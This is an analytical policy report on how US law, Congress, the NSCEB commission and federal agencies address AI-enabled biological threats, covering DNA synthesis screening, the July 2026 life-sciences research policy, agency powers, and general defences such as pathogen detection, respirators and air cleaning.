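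Congress has had little time to consider these bills. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act had no Republican lead sponsor, and its bipartisan successor did not appear until January 2026. The American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists Klobuchar as the bill's only co-sponsor and shows no action after its introduction. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) dates the House bill August 31, which left only four months of that Congress.

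Committee boundaries make the problem worse. H.R. 10197 went to Energy and Commerce, while H.R. 3029 came through the Science Committee. The Science Committee moved fastest, but it oversees NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate industry. Mehta and Hopkins say that jurisdictional and partisan disputes can stop even bipartisan bills, at a time when Congress is enacting fewer laws than ever.

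Many Republicans were also reluctant to create new rules for business, and Babin praised H.R. 3029 largely because it would not create any. Voting for S. 3741 would mean accepting a regulator, audits and lawsuits, which is much harder for them even if they agree about the danger.

Members also had reason to wait for the White House. Trump's 2025 order called for a new funding rule and a strategy for extending screening to those the rule would not cover, so a cautious committee could reasonably hold off until it saw both. The funding rule came out two days after the November 2026 elections, which left little time to write a law around it.

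### What the next Congress inherits

Any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027, when the 120th Congress begins, will expire. That includes H.R. 3029, which would have to pass the House again unless the Senate acts first. Sponsors can reintroduce the same bills, but the committees must start over.

NTI wants the sponsors and committee leaders to combine S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 into one bill and pass it early in the new Congress. Unlike S. 3741, NTI's version would cover suppliers' sales to foreign customers as well as American ones. Commerce would write the rules, and NIST would test screening software, including on sequences designed by AI.

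The new Congress will also have to make any law work alongside NSTM-6. S. 3741 would replace earlier federal guidelines only if they are voluntary, so it would not replace NSTM-6, which is a condition of funding. Unless members change that clause, suppliers might need approval under two separate systems. NTI's plan would reduce the duplication because NIST is already preparing to verify screening software for the White House policy.

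According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could write the White House policy into law, draft an alternative, or leave the matter to the executive branch and monitor the results. By waiting, Congress would learn whether NIST can make verification work, but suppliers with only private customers could still skip screening in the meantime. Even if Congress passed a bill with S. 3741's one-year timetable in spring 2027, the Commerce rules would not be due until spring 2028, about six months after NSTM-6 takes full effect for federally funded researchers.

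## The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

S. 3741 and the bills to prepare biological data for AI all reflect recommendations from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). Congress created this temporary advisory commission in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The founding provision, posted as *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (U.S. Congress, 2023), does not mention AI. It required the commission to study biotechnology as it affects the Department of Defense and listed twelve subjects to consider, including American competitiveness, which came first, and the risk from military uses of biotechnology.

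The law provided for 12 members, eight chosen by the leaders of the two Armed Services committees and four by the House and Senate party leaders. By April 2025 the commission had 11. Four sit in Congress: Senators Todd Young, the Republican chairman, and Alex Padilla, a Democrat, and Representatives Stephanie Bice, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat. The rest come from industry, universities, defence and intelligence. They include the vice chair, Michelle Rozo, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had chaired a similar commission on AI.

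The original law would have closed the commission in October 2026, 18 months after its final report. A 2024 bill, the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act*, proposed December 31, 2026 instead, and the commission's authority now expires on that date.

### How a recommendation becomes law

NSCEB can only advise, so it needs members of Congress to adopt its ideas. Its staff help turn recommendations into draft legislation and look for sponsors from both parties. In August 2026, NSCEB announced that it was publishing drafts of bills not yet introduced, for any member to take up. Commissioners who sit in Congress can also sponsor bills themselves, as Young and Padilla did with the Web of Biological Data Act and Khanna did with two bills on the biotechnology workforce.

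The most reliable route into law is the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. NSCEB began using it before finishing its final report. The act passed in December 2024 contained measures derived from proposals the commission had made that May, including an annual Pentagon roadmap for biotechnology (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *FY 2025 NDAA Includes Biotechnology Provisions*).

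This route is much better suited to instructing the Pentagon than to regulating private companies, because the Armed Services committees, which write the defence bill and chose most of the commissioners, do not oversee the DNA industry.

### The interim report and the options paper

NSCEB submitted an interim report in December 2023. Its three aims were to prepare the government for an age of biology, speed up innovation, and protect against misuse. On misuse, *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) quotes the commission's observation that nobody had codified best practices for synthesis screening or for safeguards inside synthesis machines. The commission planned to assess ways of doing so.

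The commission's staff addressed AI in a series of white papers in January 2024. The first, NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024), called for policies to keep the US at the forefront of both technologies while encouraging responsible development. The fourth, NSCEB's *Policy Options for AIxBio* (2024), offered eleven ideas the commission was considering.

Seven of the eleven proposals would promote innovation. They include a central office for biological data, a computing cluster dedicated to biology, and a network of cloud labs, automated laboratories that researchers operate remotely. Two would provide oversight. One would have NIST supervise an independent group that assesses the risks of AI models quickly enough not to delay innovation. The other would have AI developers and scientific journals write guidance on publishing the code of potentially harmful models.

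Under the last two, intelligence agencies would assess AI-related biological threats every year, and a new office would compare the US with its rivals. The staff wanted this comparison in order to "appropriately calibrate AIxBio oversight policies to prevent ceding any competitive advantage". Competition with China was therefore a reason both to develop AI and to limit how strictly it was regulated.

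### What biosecurity groups asked for

The Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University replied jointly in April 2024. They commended NSCEB for making protection against misuse one of its three aims and for its interest in monitoring wastewater for pathogens. They also strongly supported one of the paper's innovation proposals, a consortium of government, industry and universities, because AI developers and officials needed somewhere to share red-teaming results.

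Hopkins and colleagues objected mainly to the way the staff had linked oversight to competition. They agreed that the government should know how the US compared with other countries, but thought the main purpose of the rules should be to protect the public, above all from pandemics.

They asked for two additional requirements. The first would require developers of highly capable models to test them for pandemic-level risks before release and reduce any risks they found. The second would require DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to screen every order and customer, and require buyers to use only companies that did so, regardless of who funded the research.

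The groups also wanted changes to several of the existing options. They said officials should review potentially harmful algorithms before publication. Cloud labs should verify their users and samples and keep records of experiments, because these labs could turn a model's output into physical material. Before collecting and standardising more data, the government should decide how to handle new datasets that could increase pandemic risk. The groups argued that guarding against this narrow set of dangers would not obstruct the vast majority of work on AI and biotechnology.

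### AI in the final report

The commission published *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* in April 2025. It makes 49 recommendations, chiefly that the federal government spend at least $15 billion over five years. The commissioners unanimously concluded that China was close to dominating biotechnology and that the US had three years to respond. They proposed a two-track strategy to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down".

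AI matters to this strategy mainly because it could let scientists design biology without fully understanding it. The commission's favourite example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection whose strict quality and labelling rules made its data usable for training. Most other biological data is scattered and inconsistently organised, so researchers can spend months assembling what they need to answer one question.

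NSCEB recommended that NIST create standards for researchers "to ensure that U.S. biological data is ready for use in AI models". This is the only one of the 49 headline recommendations that mentions AI. NIST would spend two years defining AI-ready data and testing the definition, then three years applying the requirement to large federally funded datasets. Researchers would have to supply the raw data with machine-readable descriptions and make it available to other software within a year. A Senate bill, S. 4069, would start this work.

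NSCEB also recommended that the Energy Department build the Web of Biological Data that the Young and Padilla bill proposes. It wanted safeguards to match the sensitivity of the data, but its examples of sensitive data are medical records, human genomes, farm yields and manufacturing conditions, which raise questions of privacy and commercial secrecy. None involves pathogens, although the biosecurity groups had asked for rules on dangerous datasets a year earlier.

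NSCEB proposed a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. Its director would "coordinate interagency actions on biotechnology competition and regulation" and oversee biotechnology spending through a post in the White House budget office. The director's seven main duties include writing a national strategy, simplifying regulation and assessing the security implications of new biotechnology. None mentions AI or biosecurity by name, though the security assessments could cover both.

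In its biosecurity recommendation, the commission says Congress must tell the executive branch to "advance safe, secure, and responsible biotechnology research and innovation". That wording doesn't mention AI or synthesis screening, although the commission did want screening rules. The commission gave the recommendation high priority, making it one of 18 in which it says Congress "must" act. For AI-ready data, it says only that Congress "should".

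NSCEB also urged the Pentagon to deploy a system that could detect any pathogen, including previously unknown ones. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, opens with the commission's appeal for early detection. A member of Congress who read only the commission's list of 49 recommendations would miss that appeal, because it appears in the introduction to a group of four recommendations on other subjects: American investment in China, export controls, military wargames and intelligence.

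### Competition and danger

A count based on the headings and wording of each proposal shows how much more attention the commission gave to competition than to danger.

| Purpose | Options paper, January 2024 (11 options) | Final report, April 2025 (49 recommendations) |
|---|---|---|
| Supply data, computing, laboratories or partners for AI in biology | 7 | 4: the Web of Biological Data, AI-ready standards, gene sequencing on public lands, cloud labs |
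| Compare the US with rivals or counter them | 1 | 10: an office to analyse global competition, and nine recommendations under headings that name China |
| Guard against harm from biotechnology or AI | 3: independent risk assessments, guidance on harmful algorithms, yearly threat assessments | 1: safe, secure and responsible research |

The other 34 recommendations in the final report cover areas such as investment, manufacturing, military purchasing, training and alliances. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the options paper was only about AI and the final report covered all of biotechnology. Still, the final report includes the options paper's proposals for data, cloud labs and a comparison with rivals, but not its proposal for an independent group to assess AI models.

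The count slightly understates the commission's concern about danger. The nine recommendations under headings that name China include those on wargames and intelligence, which are partly about biological weapons. The commission also wanted the US to work with other countries on biosafety and biosecurity, "including China where prudent". But the dangers it describes most vividly, such as genetically enhanced soldiers and microbes that weaken bridges, come from hostile states. Only one sentence, in the introduction to the section on adversaries, is about non-state attackers, who are the main worry in most developers' safety policies.

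One reason for this emphasis was NSCEB's mandate to advise on national defence. The commission left the full range of biological threats to a separate body, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, because many of them exist without biotechnology. NSCEB also argued that mastering the technology is the best deterrent to biological attack, so winning the competition would also offer protection.

That argument works fairly well for vaccines and detection, where a stronger American industry could respond faster to any outbreak, but less well for AI models. A model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer because an American company built it first, and better training data could make it more capable. The risk assessments that NSCEB's staff suggested in 2024 would have addressed this problem more directly.

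Not all biosecurity groups objected to the change in emphasis. The Federation of American Scientists, one of the four groups behind the 2024 response, supported the final report and all its recommendations in its *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025). It praised the recommendations for promoting the industry's growth and keeping the US competitive.

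### The record in Congress

By NSCEB's count, 40 of its recommendations had received bipartisan legislative action in the House or Senate by August 1, 2026. Members of Congress had introduced 32 standalone bipartisan bills based on its work, and presidents had signed 26 provisions into law. Those provisions reflected 25 recommendations, in full or in part, according to NSCEB's September newsletter.

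About half of the 49 recommendations had therefore become law in some form within 16 months, an impressive result for a body that can only advise. But "legislative action" seems to include introducing a bill, and a provision counts even if it carries out only a small part of a recommendation. Progress also slowed. NSCEB (2026) counted 21 provisions in law on January 1. The total reached 26 by June and stayed there through July, while the number of standalone bills kept rising.

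Few of the best-known provisions concern biosecurity. The closest, in the defence act for fiscal 2025, requires the intelligence agencies to write a strategy for countering foreign adversaries' use of biotechnology, which could cover biological weapons among many other uses.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 mostly strengthens the Pentagon's biotechnology work. McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* describes a new Biotechnology Management Office to oversee research, a national security strategy for biotechnology and more domestic manufacturing. According to the Association of American Universities' *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, the Pentagon must also report on the security implications of emerging biotechnologies, which could include biological threats.

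The BIOSECURE Act restricts business with certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers, as NSCEB had recommended, to protect supply chains and sensitive data. Despite its name, it does not regulate dangerous pathogens.

None of these provisions requires DNA suppliers to screen orders or AI developers to test models. S. 3741, which would implement NSCEB's screening recommendation, was still in committee. The White House adopted part of that recommendation through NSTM-6 in November 2026. In August, before NSTM-6, the commission had counted nine of its recommendations as reflected in executive actions.

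The proposed coordination office has also made little progress. Soon after the final report, members of Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act to create it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). In July 2026 the commission was still arguing for the office. By then the House Appropriations Committee had acknowledged that central coordination was important, and wanted the White House budget office to report on total biotechnology spending and on gaps and overlaps in regulation.

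The defence bill for fiscal 2027 is the last that Congress can pass before the commission closes. NSCEB highlighted provisions in the committee versions such as prizes for biotechnology research, a review of military product specifications and a briefing on shelf-stable blood. The commission is still publishing on a wide range of subjects. Its September paper was about brain–computer interfaces, and *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America’s Fertilizer Supply* (Bergeson, 2026) summarises another from October 15. NSCEB has asked outside organisations to choose one new action each to advance its cause in 2027, when the commission will have no staff to draft bills or find sponsors.

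## Which US agencies answer for AI-enabled biological threats

According to the Congressional Research Service, apart from the rules of the Federal Select Agent Program, no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties. Those rules apply to a list of dangerous agents and toxins. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) puts the list at 63 entries. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, runs the programme with the Agriculture Department. A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register, accept inspections and report any theft, loss or release, and the FBI vets the people who will have access. Offenders can face fines or prison, regardless of who funded their research.

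The programme has the same weakness as list-based DNA screening, because AI might help someone design a dangerous pathogen that is not on the list. A separate criminal law bans biological weapons and any attempt, threat or conspiracy involving them, but it doesn't set safety rules for laboratories, DNA suppliers or AI developers.

### Who holds which powers

The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy spread its goals across fifteen federal agencies, Nabi writes. But a role in the strategy does not confer legal authority, and the bodies that matter most for AI-enabled threats can do less than their roles suggest.

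| Body | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| White House offices | Direct agencies and set conditions on federal funding | Need a law from Congress to regulate most privately funded work |
| Commerce: NIST, including CAISI | Writes standards, tests AI models by agreement, verifies DNA screening tools | Cannot make a developer submit a model |
| Commerce: export control office | Requires licences to export certain pathogens, equipment and technical information | Does not control ordinary sales within the US |
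| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Select agent rules, grant conditions, quarantine and emergency powers | Little hold over privately funded work on unlisted agents |
| Agriculture | Select agent rules for animal and plant diseases, quarantine of livestock and crops | No power over AI models |
| Homeland Security | Border inspection, early warning of biological events | No power to assess AI tools before release |
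| Energy | Runs national laboratories that can do classified testing | Tests private models only if developers agree |
| Defense | Develops protection for the armed forces, helps civilian agencies on request | Generally cannot police or regulate civilians |
| FBI | Investigates biological weapons crimes, vets people for select agent access | Cannot set safety rules for laboratories, suppliers or developers |

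Nearly all these powers depend on federal money, a suspected crime or something physical, such as a pathogen or a shipment. A privately developed AI model usually involves none of these. Export controls come closest to covering such a model because they can apply to technical know-how as well as goods, but they generally exempt published information.

The Energy Department is well placed to test models for sensitive abilities because its national laboratories employ biologists and can handle classified information. Executive Order 14110 required the department to develop tools for testing whether AI could produce biological and other threats, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The department can still contribute through CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants CAISI to use the taskforce to test biological design tools as well as chatbots.

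### The Homeland Security study

The same order required the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI might worsen chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) says the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the study with help from Energy Department experts, AI companies and outside evaluators. The White House received it in April 2024, and it became public in June.

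The study identified risks from weak rules as well as capable models. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes the study's warning that "known limitations" in biological and chemical security rules, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, intended or not. One concern was that a customer might use cloud labs to make parts of a weapon remotely and perhaps anonymously. The study also found that the US had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for overseeing AI research and development, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

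Homeland Security recommended keeping some sensitive biological data out of public databases that could be used to train AI. It wanted the government to write standard test questions for language models and decide which answers were unacceptably dangerous. It also proposed checking the customers of high-risk tools and teaching red teamers who passed a background check about real threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, told FedScoop that the leading developers wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how".

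None of the recommendations was binding. The department planned to pursue them through coordination groups led by the White House, but the executive order behind the study was revoked seven months after publication. The office, which Congress had created in 2018 and failed to reauthorize in 2023, did not last much longer. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reported that it had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

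The Department of Homeland Security's spending law for fiscal 2026 broke up its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, as Coyle (2026) explains in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*. The office's radiation scanners went to the border agency and its training to FEMA. A coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had led the office. Coyle, who writes about chemical security, thinks some of these moves make sense but expects the coordinator to have much less influence than the assistant secretary had.

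### Fewer people to coordinate

When agencies disagree, the White House has to settle the dispute, because no agency can give the others orders. The White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). At times under Trump, nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. Former officials said it relied instead on a changing group that included a part-timer from RAND and a junior fellow without a security clearance.

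The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress had required, also lost its staff. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025. In July 2026 the administration put one official in charge of it and appointed a biosecurity specialist to the National Security Council. The council had earlier closed its health security unit, and reorganisations had split up biological threat teams at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security.

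The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* cautions against treating every reorganisation as a decline. It sees some sense in moving pandemic work into the National Security Council (NSC), where other biodefence staff already worked. That is a fair defence of the new structure but not of the staffing, which the Atlantic Council also wants to increase. A former official told NOTUS that Trump's own biological research policies were so late because of turnover at the NSC and at OSTP, the White House science office.

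Officials have shown more interest in AI-enabled biological threats since the spring of 2026, when new AI models proved able to hack into computer networks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI has given a series of briefings on biological risks to the White House and half a dozen agencies. None of these agencies is in charge, so a developer has to warn several of them.

### The research policy of July 2026

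On July 20, 2026, OSTP approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It replaces a 2024 policy and the earlier oversight that policy built on, including the 2017 guidance behind HHS's P3CO Framework. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. It also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and people of concern.

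The ban applies to any agent that fits the description, so unlike the select agent programme, it does not depend on a list. A single government-wide body must review any project that might produce one of the prohibited results before an agency can fund it. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into these categories. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals for which researchers answered no, and an institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false answer.

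The policy treats computer modelling separately. It applies if a federally funded team plans to use a computer design to make or modify an organism and the result would meet the definition. A team that only builds the design software, or uses it to design new organisms without making them, may continue unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved.

There is good reason to regulate computer designs less strictly than laboratory work. A design cannot infect anyone, and the Congressional Research Service notes that scientists must make and test it to learn whether it has any practical use. Stricter rules would also burden researchers who use the same software to develop vaccines and drugs. But a team can publish a model or a design, and a privately funded laboratory can then do the physical work without coming under the policy.

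OSTP will convene an interagency group on AI and biology to monitor developments in this area, but the policy gives the group no power to restrict a model. The list of fields that the review body must cover includes cybersecurity but not AI, though the body may add others.

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports another concern, that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. HHS argues that one clear standard will work better than several complex ones, and says in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the rules do not prohibit the development of essential medical products. The policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one section, until mid-November, but 180 days in another, until mid-January 2027. An earlier suspension of funding for potentially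 dangerous work continues until the guidance and the review system are in place.

### Why the rules stop short of AI developers

According to a footnote in the July policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the US would require a new statute. The president can set conditions on federal grants, but those conditions don't bind people who receive no federal money.

NSTM-6, the November policy on DNA synthesis screening, has the same legal basis. Universities accept its conditions in return for research funding, and DNA suppliers meet them to keep universities as customers. A company that sells access to a chatbot needs no life sciences grant and supplies no DNA, so the government has nothing to withhold from it under this policy. If the company also ran a federally funded biology laboratory, the laboratory would have to buy DNA from an approved supplier, but the policy would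 still not cover the chatbot.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. That duty ended with the order, and a duty to report test results would not by itself let an agency stop a model's release. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), discusses the act in an appendix.

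### One case from chatbot to outbreak

If an AI company's safety team notices a user asking worrying questions about a virus that is not a select agent, the company can close the account and call the FBI, but no federal law specifically requires it to tell anyone. The FBI can investigate if the conversation suggests a threat or an attempt to make a weapon, though much of what worries a safety team will be legal. No agency can order the company to tighten its filters, and the company has no duty to warn its competitors, so the user can try another company's model.

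The user then orders DNA, and the supplier's software flags the order. Once NSTM-6 is fully in force, an approved supplier's software will alert the FBI or another federal authority. A supplier that serves only private customers can stay outside the system and decide whether to fill the order or report it. Even if the FBI receives an alert, it may not know about the chatbot conversation, since nobody had to report it.

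Next, the user modifies the virus in a laboratory that receives no federal money. The July policy only "strongly encouraged" such laboratories to adopt equivalent oversight, with a warning that not doing so might affect their chances of federal funding later. Because the virus is not a select agent, the laboratory does not have to register with the select agent programme or undergo its inspections. Without evidence of a crime, federal officials will have great difficulty stopping the work.

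The government would have more influence if the laboratory belonged to a university with federal life sciences grants. The university would have to look for dangerous gain-of-function research on its premises, including privately funded projects, and report it to its main federal funder once a year. It could lose its grants if it failed to report. But the policy only encourages universities to stop such work when it is privately funded, and an annual report could arrive long after the experiment ended.

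If an outbreak follows, agencies no longer lack the authority to act. Doctors and laboratories report unusual illness to state health departments under state law, and the CDC helps the states investigate. HHS can declare a public health emergency. The Department of Agriculture takes part if the disease affects livestock, and the FBI does if anyone suspects an attack. Their priorities may conflict, for example when doctors want to share samples quickly and the FBI wants to preserve evidence. One former official told NOTUS that "somebody needs to break the tie". That job falls to the White House, where three policy councils now share responsibility for pandemic preparedness.

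The FBI would also have to trace the source of the outbreak. NSTM-6 requires approved suppliers to keep order records, which would help. No general federal rule requires AI developers to keep users' conversations, so the earliest evidence in the case could be lost before the rest.

### One lead agency or several?

The most ambitious remedy is a new agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), by Sam Weiss Evans, argues that no government body has the primary job of detecting and preventing biological threats to the US. Responsibilities have accumulated as officials responded to one problem after another, and each programme detects only the dangers its own tools can find. NSCEB's members also agreed unanimously that the country needed a consolidated body. S. 3741's review of federal powers could be a first step towards one.

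Evans estimates that a single agency would have introduced DNA synthesis screening in 18 months instead of two decades. This is hard to test, and recent experience gives some reason to doubt it. OSTP alone was responsible for replacing the screening framework and finished fifteen months late. A permanent agency with its own specialists might have done better, since staff turnover seems to have caused much of the delay. But the pandemic office also had a mandate from Congress, and it still stood empty for about a year.

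Dividing authority has practical advantages. The Department of Agriculture knows how to contain a disease in cattle, the FBI can make arrests, and NIST can test software without having to punish the company that wrote it. Divided authority also limits the damage when a president neglects one office. The select agent rules, which two departments enforce under statute, kept their legal force while the White House team shrank. Mergers also may not last. Congress formed Homeland Security's weapons office by combining two others and broke it up eight years later.

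Nabi would instead give new powers to existing bodies. In a February 2026 article, he proposed that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, lead the testing of powerful biological design tools before release, and that Homeland Security's weapons office enforce mandatory synthesis screening. That office no longer existed by May. It is also unclear who would lead the testing, because Nabi assigns the same task to CAISI elsewhere in the article. CAISI seems the better choice, since DARPA funds research and has little experience of regulating companies.

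The Atlantic Council wants the national security adviser to take charge of biodefence. That would need no new agency, and the adviser has the standing to settle disputes between departments. But KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists Marco Rubio as both national security adviser and secretary of state. He would have little time for biodefence without a strong staff.

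Other proposals focus on AI. In his June letter to OSTP, Ossoff (2026) asked whether Congress should create an agency with authority over AI and emerging technologies. Anthropic's policy framework, proposed the same month, would require leading developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks and answer to a government agency. Either approach could close the gap at the start of the invented case, but neither would give anyone control over the privately funded laboratory.

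Moving existing powers into one agency would not close those gaps either, because no agency holds the missing powers now. Congress would first have to decide what AI developers must report and which experiments are too dangerous to do without permission. It could then give the new duties to agencies that already do similar work. The select agent programme inspects private laboratories, and Commerce already works with AI developers through CAISI. This would probably be quicker than building a new agency, though the White House would still need enough permanent staff to settle disputes during an outbreak.

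## Whether the AI framing draws biosecurity away from general defences

New duties for AI developers would do nothing to stop a virus that jumps from animals to people. Some specialists worry that biosecurity is spending its limited influence on such rules and neglecting general defences, the measures that work whatever the pathogen and whether or not AI was involved. Their argument has four steps:

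1. Biosecurity has limited attention, staff and political support.
2. Presenting biological risk as an AI problem directs these towards controls on models and information.
3. Such controls do little against natural outbreaks, accidents or skilled attackers.
4. General defences therefore lose support they would otherwise have had.

### Who makes the argument

The security analyst Joshua Huminski warned early on, in The Hill's *Exploring the future of AI and biology*, that the subject was a "bright shiny object" that could overshadow nearer threats, such as falling vaccination rates and the use of known pathogens as weapons. Bray, who worked on the US response to the 2001 anthrax attacks, goes further in *Biological Smoke Detectors*. He argues that restricting AI's access to biological data would fail and would distract from detection systems that also catch natural outbreaks.

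Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, takes the danger from AI more seriously. He uses AI in his own bioengineering research and thinks it already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses. He worries that a quarrel between people who expect a civilisation-ending supervirus and people who dismiss the idea will drown out the case for ordinary pandemic defence.

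The RAND researchers Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, write that significant work has gone into evaluating AI tools for biological risk, while practical steps to reduce the risk are underdeveloped. An article by Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, also illustrates the pull towards AI controls. In 2023 he had to advise whether to alert President Biden after H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed to look for sustained spread between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unexpected rise, and waited.

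The same hospital data would have been just as useful if the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Yet the three warning signs Panjabi proposes for AI lead to other measures: independent tests of models, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider synthesis screening.

Biosecurity is shorter of people than of money. Coefficient Giving has increased its grants for both biosecurity and AI, so it did not have to choose between them. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that the interventions exist but lack teams to deploy them. But a virologist who can judge a chatbot's answers is rarely the person who would design a respirator or run a sewage-sampling network, so AI work competes with general defences mainly for capable generalists and for politicians' time.

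### How general defences work

The RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) sorts the worst pathogens by how they behave. A "fast" pathogen spreads and kills before vaccines are ready, a "silent" one infects much of the population before anyone looks ill, and a "saturating" one multiplies and persists in the environment. The defences would be the same whether the pathogen came from evolution, a laboratory accident or an AI-assisted attacker.

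Early detection is the main need against a silent pathogen. An ordinary test detects only one named virus, so it misses any pathogen nobody thought to test for. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then matches the fragments to known organisms and flags any that look engineered or are becoming more common.

Patel and colleagues suggest sequencing 145 billion short fragments of genetic material a day from aircraft sewage at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer ones from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. The sewage figure is so large because any one virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage.

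Detection helps only if somebody acts on it. Bray cites an air-quality alert at the Pentagon in June 2026 as an example of the approach working, although officials found no hazard. A national network would produce many more false alarms, so officials would need to agree in advance on what should trigger a response, as Panjabi's team did.

The study recommends stockpiling reusable rubber respirators to protect workers in essential services from a fast pathogen. The respirators would filter the air people breathe out as well as in, so an infected wearer would also protect others. The study also recommends equipment that cleans the air in vital workplaces at a rate equivalent to replacing it 2.5 times an hour.

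In a rough calculation for a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus settles at the rate people breathe it out divided by the rate at which ventilation and filters remove it. If the room already has one air change an hour, adding 2.5 more cuts the concentration to 1 ÷ 3.5, or 29% of what it was. If everyone also wears a mask that stops 90% of particles in each direction, exposure falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 29%, or about 0.3% of its original level.

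The RAND team set its requirements using the Wells-Riley model, which gives the chance of infection as 1 − e<sup>−n</sup>, where *n* is the number of infectious doses a person inhales. One dose infects about 63% of people. Someone who would inhale three doses without protection has a 95% chance of infection, which the masks and air cleaning together reduce to less than 1%.

Neither formula includes the pathogen's origin. AI could still matter if it helped someone make a virus that spreads more easily, which would raise *n* and require better masks or more air cleaning. Moulange, the AI and biosecurity specialist, told Wiblin that people can engineer worse things than nature has produced.

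Saturating pathogens are the hardest case, because people could not safely take their masks off. The study proposes shelters supplied with filtered air at slightly higher pressure than outside, so that air leaks out rather than in. For now, it recommends only building and testing prototypes.

Vaccines and treatments must match the pathogen, but governments can do much of the work before an outbreak. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, wants libraries of vaccines developed in advance and ready-made plans for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Moulange says that several vaccines against whole families of viruses, such as all influenzas or all coronaviruses, have reached phase 2 or 3 clinical trials.

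Patel and colleagues say their work is neither precise nor conclusive. They also assume a swift bureaucracy and wide public compliance, which seems optimistic after the disputes over masks during COVID-19. Nabi writes in War on the Rocks (2026) that it was once right to combine pandemic preparedness with defence against biological weapons, but he questions whether the conditions that justified this still exist. A deliberate attack requires police, intelligence and forensic work that a natural outbreak does not. But an air filter removes virus particles equally well in both cases, so separate programmes for physical defences would mostly duplicate each other.

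### What controls on AI leave uncovered

Model safeguards cannot prevent natural outbreaks and can prevent only a few accidents, for example by stopping a chatbot from giving a beginner unsafe laboratory advice. Their value against skilled attackers is harder to judge.

Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards or slower development of the leading models would hold back biological threats, partly because the most important tools for biological design are not chatbots. He estimates that the best success rate for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target rose, with the help of AI, from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. At those rates, a team that needed ten working designs would have to test about 20 instead of 10,000.

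Moulange says most specialised biological tools are already free to download. He thinks the most promising safeguard for open-weight language models is to train them without dangerous data. Undoing this safeguard currently takes hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing, but he expects the cost to fall to thousands within two years.

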